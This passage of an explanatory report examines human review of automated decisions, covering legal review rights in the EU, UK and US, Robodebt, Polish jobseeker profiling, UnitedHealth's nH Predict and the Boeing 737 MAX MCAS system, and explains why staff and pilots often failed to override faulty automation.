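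The finding is a recommendation to government and does not bind courts. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government had made no commitments by its deadline to respond. Until ministers or judges adopt such a test, organisations will be the first to judge their own reviewers.

For example, if HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved in suspending Child Benefit, Article 22C gave claimants no rights, even after it came into force. Under the committee's approach, it is doubtful that the staff were meaningfully involved, because they had so little information to go on.

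### Human review in US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems or stop using them.

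Two of those practices concern human control. Agencies must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with fail-safes to limit harm. They must also, "when appropriate", give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, and may use an existing appeals process. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

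| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | US: M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Those for which AI output is a principal basis and the effects are significant |
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission, with limits on sensitive data | Permission if the agency follows minimum practices |
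| Human review | A right under contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law sets safeguards | A right in all covered cases | Required of agencies when appropriate |
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The advantage of the American test is that it covers decisions an official formally takes if AI output was their principal basis, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a signature. Its weakness is enforcement. The memorandum instructs agencies but does not create a right like those in the GDPR, so a person whose agency ignores it has to rely on whatever appeal the law on her benefit already provides. It also dropped a requirement in the Biden administration's version that agencies notify people of adverse decisions in which AI played a part. Someone who does not know that software produced a result may appeal without challenging the part that was wrong. The memorandum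 does not cover decisions by private organizations, and appeals against US health insurers follow their own rules.

### Robodebt: half a million debts and one faulty calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of a government having to reverse automated decisions on a mass scale. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not AI. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on income support had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain, sometimes about work from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated what they should have received. The department then claimed any overpayment it had calculated as a debt.

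Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. He was entitled to the full A$500 in each fortnight without work, but using his average income reduces that to A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills him for A$5,850 that he does not owe. The method gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, but it failed people with irregular work, who are likely to need income support for part of a year.

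People who challenged their debts often won. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, among them the law professor Terry Carney, set debts aside because a person's average income did not prove what they had earned in a given fortnight. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have produced a public ruling on whether the method was lawful. The tribunal's first-tier decisions were private and set no precedent, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same demand to thousands of others.

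The same thing nearly happened in court. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt to zero, and the government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, had lost a tax refund of about A$1,700 to a debt she did not owe. The government conceded her case in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared the demand invalid. A week earlier the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

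Amato's case ended the legal argument, but resolving everyone else's debts took a class action and a political decision. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of the class action in June 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs.

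In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The claimants reopened the case because of this new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval. Divided evenly among 433,000 people, that is about A$1,100 each.

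Formally, cancelling the debts and returning the money reversed the decisions almost completely. The later payments compensated people for harm that a refund could not undo. People had borrowed, sold possessions or dealt with debt collectors over money they did not owe. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

### People who do not know, or have no time

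One objection to review rights is that they help only people who know about the decision and can contest it. TechDispatch acknowledges that people may not know they are subject to automated decision-making, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights. People drop out at each later step too, and these losses compound. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 claims. If 60% of those people learn that software was involved, half of these see that the result is wrong, and a fifth of those find the time to contest it, the agency hears from 600. The other 9,400 errors stand, and the agency may assume that the people who stayed silent agree with its decisions.

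Better notice helps with the first step. The parent learns nothing about her claim from a general statement on a website that an agency uses automated tools. A useful letter would say that software matched her to a tax record, give the income in that record and explain how to dispute it. She would then recognise the error at once. Crick similarly argues that the system should be designed to include notice, reasons, challenge and redress, alongside monitoring and the power to intervene.

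Notice does not help someone who is ill, cannot read the letter or has two jobs. Delaying the harm would help such a person most. An agency can give claimants time to respond by continuing to pay until it has heard from them or a reasonable deadline has passed. HMRC gave people time to respond when it restarted its enquiries with a month's warning. An agency that keeps paying will pay some people who are not entitled and may not recover all of the money. With a subsistence benefit, that cost is usually worth bearing, since a few weeks' overpayment is easier to put right than a few weeks without food. The same approach does not suit loans, because a bank cannot sensibly lend first and review the refusal afterwards.

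Other remedies do not depend on the affected person. TechDispatch recommends auditing and sampling, along with feedback from those affected. Sampling works well for frequent errors. If 30% of an agency's debts were wrong and officials checked 20 chosen at random against original payslips, the chance of finding no wrong debt would be 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. The check would take a small team a few days. Sampling works less well for rare errors, and officials must use evidence from outside the system, because recalculating the same average would only confirm the original result.

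Collective complaints can also include people who would never have acted alone, as the French drivers' case did. But Robodebt suggests a further duty that review laws mostly lack. When a reviewer or tribunal finds that the method was wrong, not just the facts of one case, the agency should have to stop using it, search for every other decision based on it and reverse those decisions without waiting for requests. HMRC showed that this is practicable when its belated payroll check restored payments before claimants asked.

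## Staff discouraged from overruling an algorithm: Polish job centres and US nursing-home coverage

Staff can have formal authority to overrule a system and still almost never use it. In Poland, job-centre advisers could change the category an algorithm gave each jobseeker, but in the system's first months they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In the United States, the insurer UnitedHealth says an algorithm only informs its decisions about nursing-home care, while journalists and patients say staff are under pressure to follow it. The evidence for the Polish case comes largely from official data and academic research, while much of the American case is still in dispute.

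### How the Polish algorithm sorted jobseekers

Between 2014 and 2019, every Polish job centre had to place each unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance". People in the first profile were supposedly the easiest to employ and mainly got help finding vacancies. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of support, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could use none of the regular programmes, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Job centres rarely ran the optional programmes meant for this third group. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2% of jobseekers were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

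The algorithm was a simple points system and did not use AI. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the scoring. The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from registration data such as age, sex and length of unemployment. An adviser asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answers from a list that the jobseeker did not see. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability". A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and one above 59 put them in the third.

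Every woman received one point for her sex. A man who scored 59 could apply for training, but a woman with otherwise identical answers scored 60 and could not. The system also scored attitudes, adding 7 points if people said that the job centre should find them work and 4 if they had registered mainly to get health insurance.

### Why advisers rarely changed a profile

The adviser had the final say and could replace the algorithm's profile with another. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?") (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports ministry data for the first six months, when advisers accepted 99.4% of profiles. About half of the advisers never changed a profile, and 32% of job centres made no changes. Changes were probably more common in later years, but they stayed below 4%.

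Advisers could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also warned them that it recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, identify the required justification as one reason advisers were reluctant to change profiles. Advisers also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each adviser, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Spending two minutes on a justification would have made such an interview nearly 40% longer.

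Advisers also had little guidance on when to disagree with the algorithm. TechDispatch lists insufficient training and a lack of clear rules on overrides among the system's faults. The ministry's handbook told advisers they could change a profile if a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This encouraged them to doubt the jobseeker's honesty, although the algorithm could also be wrong.

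Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to TechDispatch. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. An adviser who accepted a wrong profile ran much less risk, because nobody asked her for a reason and the jobseeker had no formal right to appeal it.

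These pressures differ from automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused on such cognitive limits and neglected the setting in which caseworkers supervise software. It groups the influences on Polish advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training on automation bias would not help an adviser who already knows that a profile is wrong but whose manager has forbidden her to change it.

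*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that some advisers who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. The interview gave them room to do this. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so advisers had to decide which other answer to select. If an adviser chooses answers to produce the profile she wants, she has in effect overridden the algorithm, but the system records that she accepted its result.

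The ministry nevertheless used staff acceptance as evidence that the algorithm worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that its developers had not properly tested whether the questionnaire measured employability. The developers relied on the lack of mass opposition from job-centre staff and the small number of corrections, although the ministry acknowledged in its documents that staff avoided making corrections. The ministry later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage advisers to change profiles they thought wrong.

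### How the Polish system ended

Pressure to end the system came largely from outside the job centres. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), by the digital rights group Panoptykon, criticised the system as opaque and discriminatory. Later that year, Panoptykon won a court case that forced the ministry to disclose the scoring rules. The Supreme Audit Office also found that profiling could lead to discrimination. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Staff accepted 99.4% of profiles, but these answers suggest that satisfaction with the profiles was not the reason.

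Poland's human rights commissioner took the rules to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against them unanimously in 2018. The Tribunal objected mainly on procedural grounds, because parliament had let a minister decide which personal data the system could use instead of specifying this in a statute. The ruling therefore left open how free an adviser must be to disagree with an algorithm. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

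### nH Predict and the targets for staff

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a largely fixed payment per member. An insurer therefore saves money when a member's nursing-home stay ends sooner. In 2020, UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay.

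naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how long the patient will need care. In March 2023 the health news site STAT described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer was a naviHealth client. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three further weeks of treatment.

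In November 2023 STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that management had at first expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, then narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

Such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients, because 1% of a single 20-day stay is less than five hours. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The predictions total 1,000 days, and the target allows her 10 more. If one patient needs all 10, she can give a second patient extra time only by missing her target or by moving someone else out early. The target therefore leaves her free to disagree with the algorithm about any one patient but limits how often she can do so.

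Such a target also makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, patients who cannot afford to stay will leave on that day, and the prediction will look correct in the records.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of the process. The timing suggests a link but does not show that nH Predict caused the increase.

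### The lawsuit and UnitedHealth's reply

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer ended payment after 19 days of therapy, against his doctors' advice, and that his family then paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died. It also alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and knew the algorithm was unreliable. As evidence, the plaintiffs say that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

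UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict serves as a guide to the help a patient may need, in the nursing home and after returning home, and does not make coverage decisions. The company says that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that physicians make any decision to deny care.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The court can examine these claims without reviewing Medicare's standards, because the question is whether clinical staff and physicians made the coverage decisions, as the plan documents had told members they would. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's lengthy appeals process. The ruling allowed the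 exchange of internal evidence to begin but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### What the appeal figures can prove

The complaint treats the 90% reversal rate as an error rate, which the figures do not support. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals. Even if both succeed, nobody has tested the other 998 denials. Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal.

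The health policy organisation KFF has more informative figures, which cover the whole of Medicare Advantage. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers overturned 81.7% of the denials that were appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.6% of all denials. If those reversals were correct, at least that share of denials was wrong, and the true share could be far higher because 88.3% of denials were not appealed. KFF's figures combine many insurers and kinds of care, so they can't show whether the allegations about nH Predict are true.

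A low appeal rate does not show that patients agree with denials, because many have only about a day to appeal. A Medicare Advantage plan must usually give a nursing-home patient at least two days' notice before it stops paying, and the patient must request a fast independent review by noon on the day before payment ends. Patients may also be ill, in pain or confused, and those who stay and lose the appeal must pay for the extra days themselves.

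### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but must assess the patient's condition before ending payment and may not rely on the prediction alone.

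California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. An AI tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. The law mainly protects people in state-regulated health plans. It would have done little for patients like Lokken, even if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

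Other states passed comparable laws in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making adverse decisions about medical necessity, and Maryland adopted conditions similar to California's. In Arizona, a medical director who denies care must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Even when a rule requires a doctor to decide, the doctor may do little more than sign. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not stop anyone getting care, because the review happens after treatment. Every rejection carried a doctor's name, so all of them would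 have complied with a law that required only a doctor's signature.

The newer laws require more than that, because a doctor who has not opened the file cannot have considered the patient's history. Arizona's wording comes closest to protecting the doctor's freedom to disagree. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or forbids an employer from rating staff by how closely they follow a prediction. They also focus on the person who issues the denial. According to STAT, the targets applied to case managers, who follow the patient's progress and help prepare the case that a physician reviews, so even a physician who exercises independent judgement may be relying on a file prepared under pressure.

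Green (2021) argues more broadly, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies avoid responsibility for flawed tools. The Polish ministry's reliance on staff acceptance fits that description. Clinicians are still needed, because a patient whose condition differs from the prediction needs someone who can act on the difference. But Green's objection supports adding duties for the employer. Legislators could ban targets tied to an algorithm's output, protect staff who depart from it and require insurers to report how often staff do so.

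### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A low override rate can mean that a system is accurate, that staff fail to notice its errors or that they notice but do not act. If no one overrides a correct output, the rate is:

override rate = share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors corrected

Two invented job centres, each with 1,000 cases, show the problem.

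| | Accurate system, free staff | Poor system, discouraged staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 200 |
| Errors that staff notice | 8 | 60 |
| Errors that staff correct | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Errors that remain | 4 | 194 |

Both rates are almost the same as the one in Poland.

The most direct way to tell the two offices apart is for independent assessors to review a random sample of accepted outputs without seeing the algorithm's recommendations. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about one error in the first office and about 39 in the second. Planted errors, like those in the Spanish guide to the EU's AI Act, would show how many mistakes staff notice.

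In a confidential 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked advisers at 190 Polish job centres how often they corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them.

| When a profile seemed wrong, the adviser corrected it | Share of advisers |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of advisers therefore usually or always left in place a result they believed to be wrong. This is good evidence of suppression, but suppression cannot fully explain the low override rate. Most advisers said they usually corrected such results, so the low rate also suggests that few profiles seemed wrong to them. The algorithm may have been right about the rest, or a five-minute interview may have been too short to reveal its mistakes.

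Polish job centres initially changed 0.58% of profiles overall. If every centre had changed profiles at that rate, a centre with 1,000 cases would have had about a 0.3% chance (0.9942^1,000) of changing none, yet 32% of centres changed none. Chance cannot plausibly explain that, so local conditions such as managers' instructions probably mattered a great deal.

Researchers can also study what happens when overriding the algorithm becomes easier or harder. If an agency stops requiring written justifications and overrides rise sharply while the algorithm and the cases stay the same, the requirement had been discouraging staff from overriding. UnitedHealth's records might allow a similar test. If patients' stays moved closer to the predictions after the target margin fell from 3% to 1%, with no change in the algorithm or the mix of patients, the tighter target would be the most likely cause.

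## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that pilots could not use in time

In 2018 and 2019, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly overrode a faulty automatic control, but both aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. Unlike the Polish job-centre advisers, these pilots had strong reasons to overrule the software, and no manager hindered them.

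The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the 737 MAX's flight-control software. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI because the designers relied on pilots to correct the system's errors and misjudged how quickly they would do so. The same problem can arise with a machine-learning system, whose errors may be harder to recognise.

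### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. In a stall, the wing loses lift because its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

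Boeing used MCAS to restore the required feel. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could counter this with the electric trim switches, but releasing them reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued another full nose-down command, whatever position the stabiliser had already reached. This cycle could repeat for as long as the sensor stayed faulty.

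### Four ways to resist it

| Control | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raises the nose with the elevators, the hinged panels on the stabiliser | Repeated MCAS commands could exceed what the elevators could counter |
| Electric trim switches | Stop MCAS and move the stabiliser back by motor | MCAS could start again after five seconds |
| Cutout switches | Disconnect the stabiliser's motor, which stops MCAS | Also disable the electric trim switches |
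| Manual trim wheel | Moves the stabiliser by hand | Slow, and very heavy at high speed |

Only the cutout switches could stop MCAS permanently. But they also disabled the electric trim switches, which were the easiest way to correct the stabiliser, so a crew had to move it back with those switches before using the cutout.

737 pilots had reason to expect that pulling back on the column would interrupt automatic nose-down trim, as it does in earlier 737s. Boeing bypassed that interruption for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could not have known this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. The summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), calls MCAS an "undisclosed" system.

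### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs both flights from their data recorders. On the earlier flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, which set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The shaking lasted the whole flight. After several nose-down commands, the captain cut the power with the cutout switches. He restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew flew on with the manual wheel.

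The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could work out the failure. One successful flight is weak evidence for that, especially as a third pilot in the cockpit helped. The crew did not record the stick shaker or their use of the runaway-stabiliser checklist in the aircraft's log. The Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives list this omission as a contributing factor, because neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew what had happened.

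The next day's crew faced the same false reading. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They countered it with the electric switches, and about five seconds later it acted again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them almost two minutes later.

Over the next six minutes, MCAS issued more than 20 nose-down commands, or about one every 18 seconds. The pilots countered each one with the electric trim switches but never used the cutout switches. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The last few no longer cancelled MCAS's commands, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

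### Ethiopian 302

By March 2019, pilots had been told more. In an emergency directive of 7 November 2018, the FAA instructed crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, Ethiopian Airlines revised its manuals the same day.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The stick shaker started, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, the crew made the following attempts to regain control:

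1. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain used the electric switches but only partly reversed the movement.
2. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS acted again. He cancelled this second command but not what remained of the first.
3. The crew moved the cutout switches, about 35 seconds after the first command began. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and both pilots had to pull on the column.
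4. The first officer tried the manual wheel and could not turn it.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, so the crew had evidently restored power. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The force of the air on the tail kept the wheel from turning. Cables connect the wheel to a screw that tilts the stabiliser. The pilots pulled on the column to keep the nose up, which deflected the elevators and loaded the stabiliser against the movement they needed. This load grows roughly with the square of speed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots, the aircraft's normal maximum, than at 250. The Ethiopian crew flew faster than 340 knots. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that the engines had stayed at take-off thrust, partly because of the sensor failure.

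Pilots can ease the load by briefly letting the column go forward, but this lowers the nose further and loses height, and the crew was too low to do it. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian final report describes the forces as "unbearable" and suggests that the crew restored power to find another way to relieve them.

American and Ethiopian investigators disagree about the crew's role in the crash. Ethiopia's final report attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands and says the pilots followed the procedure. The NTSB replied that the procedure included using electric trim to reduce the forces on the control column. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that this would have kept the forces manageable even after the cutout. It also objected that the report did not examine whether the crew understood how speed affects the trim wheel.

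The NTSB is probably right that a better sequence of actions would have saved the aircraft. But the crew had to choose that sequence within seconds, amid several alarms, and using the stop too early made the correction physically impossible. A design that depends on such precise timing is unsafe even if some crews get the timing right.

### The reaction times Boeing assumed

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In doing so, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it promptly. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). A US House committee put the assumed response time at about four seconds (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing,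 FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer. In a 2012 test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and judged that the result could be "catastrophic", according to the House report quoted by Fortune (2020). That test used an early version of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing extended the function to lower speeds, where it moves the stabiliser further.

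The following table shows how far the final version could have moved the stabiliser before each response, at 0.27 degrees per second.

| Basis | Time to respond | Stabiliser movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | 3 seconds | 0.8° |
| Assumption reported by the House committee | About 4 seconds | 1.1° |
| Boeing test pilot, 2012 | More than 10 seconds | 2.5°, the full command |
| Ethiopian captain's first use of electric trim | About 12 seconds | About 2.4° |

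A pilot who responds in four seconds therefore stops the movement less than halfway. One who takes 10 has to undo all of it.

One full command did not make a crash unavoidable, since the Lion Air crews survived several. The timing condition requires people to notice, decide and act before harm becomes unavoidable. Pilots could meet it at 10 seconds for a single command, but repeated commands made this much harder. Suppose a pilot reverses 80% of each 2.5-degree command. Each cycle leaves 0.5 degrees uncorrected, so after five cycles the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position. The pilot has less time to intervene with each cycle, despite responding every time.

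Boeing's tests also made the problem too easy to notice. In the simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that triggered MCAS on the accident flights. Test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, without the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings. The pilots on the accident flights had to find the cause among all these signals. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses, and recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about those responses.

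### A redesign that needs less from the pilot

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared a redesign on 18 November 2020. The agency required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Better training alone could not have met that requirement. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS.

First, the software now compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees, so the new version would not have activated on either flight. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but that matters little here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, and the alert that reports its loss requires no action from them.

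Second, MCAS can issue only one command for each period of high angle of attack. Using the electric switches pauses it but no longer resets it, and it cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value. Third, MCAS can move the stabiliser only a limited distance, which leaves the elevators enough authority for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone. A pilot can therefore still overcome MCAS by pulling back on the column if the comparison fails to catch a bad reading.

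During the review, engineers also found an extremely unlikely failure, unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensors, that produced erroneous commands and required a timely response from the pilot. Boeing added a monitor between the two flight-control computers to detect and stop such commands. The FAA found that no failure of the revised system required exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilot.

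### The alerts Congress required

The 2020 redesign dealt with MCAS, but a failed sensor could still cause much of the same confusion in the cockpit. A law passed that year required modern crew-alerting systems on newly certified airliners. In December 2022, Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval, the 737-7 and 737-10. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that Congress in return required two improvements across the MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense.

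One improvement is an enhanced angle-of-attack system. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), five software monitors check whether each sensor behaves as expected. During take-off, for example, the vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose rises, then fall back towards zero as the aircraft gains speed. If it does not, the software blocks or replaces the data and displays "AOA FAIL" for that side. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings, including the stick shaker.

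Boeing engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but the test was Boeing's own and covered only past failures, so the monitors could still miss a new kind. The switch for the stick shaker is useful in that case because it does not depend on the monitors.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets the deadlines at one and three years after the agency certifies the 737-10, which it did on 20 October 2026. From 20 October 2027, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX whose approved design lacks the improvements. From 20 October 2029, no US-registered MAX may fly without them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). Until then, airlines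 may keep flying older aircraft that have the revised MCAS but not the new alerts.

Regulators elsewhere are still checking the 737-10. Canada, which had demanded the stick-shaker switch, expects to finish in early 2027, according to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026).

### Airbus: limits that the pilot cannot push through

Boeing's redesign lets the pilot's column override MCAS. Airbus has taken a different approach since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, its flight computers prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits on angle of attack, bank, speed and structural load. A pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets close to the wing's maximum lift, but the computers prevent a stall. To remove this protection, the crew has to switch off some of the computers or the units that supply their data.

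The main argument for such limits is that a frightened pilot can pull back as hard as possible without judging where the danger begins. In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the protection allowed the captain to pull fully back before landing without risking a stall, but also that the software had damped his final nose-up input. Nobody can say how many people would have died without the protection, and there is no reliable total for lives saved by envelope protection.

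Critics of hard limits reply that a pilot may need to exceed one to avoid something worse. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific by pulling about 5 g, twice the load airliners are normally designed for. The aircraft was damaged, but the crew landed it and everyone survived. An Airbus in normal operation would have limited the load, although its protections might also have prevented the dive. Later Boeing aircraft such as the 777 use softer limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying more force to the controls.

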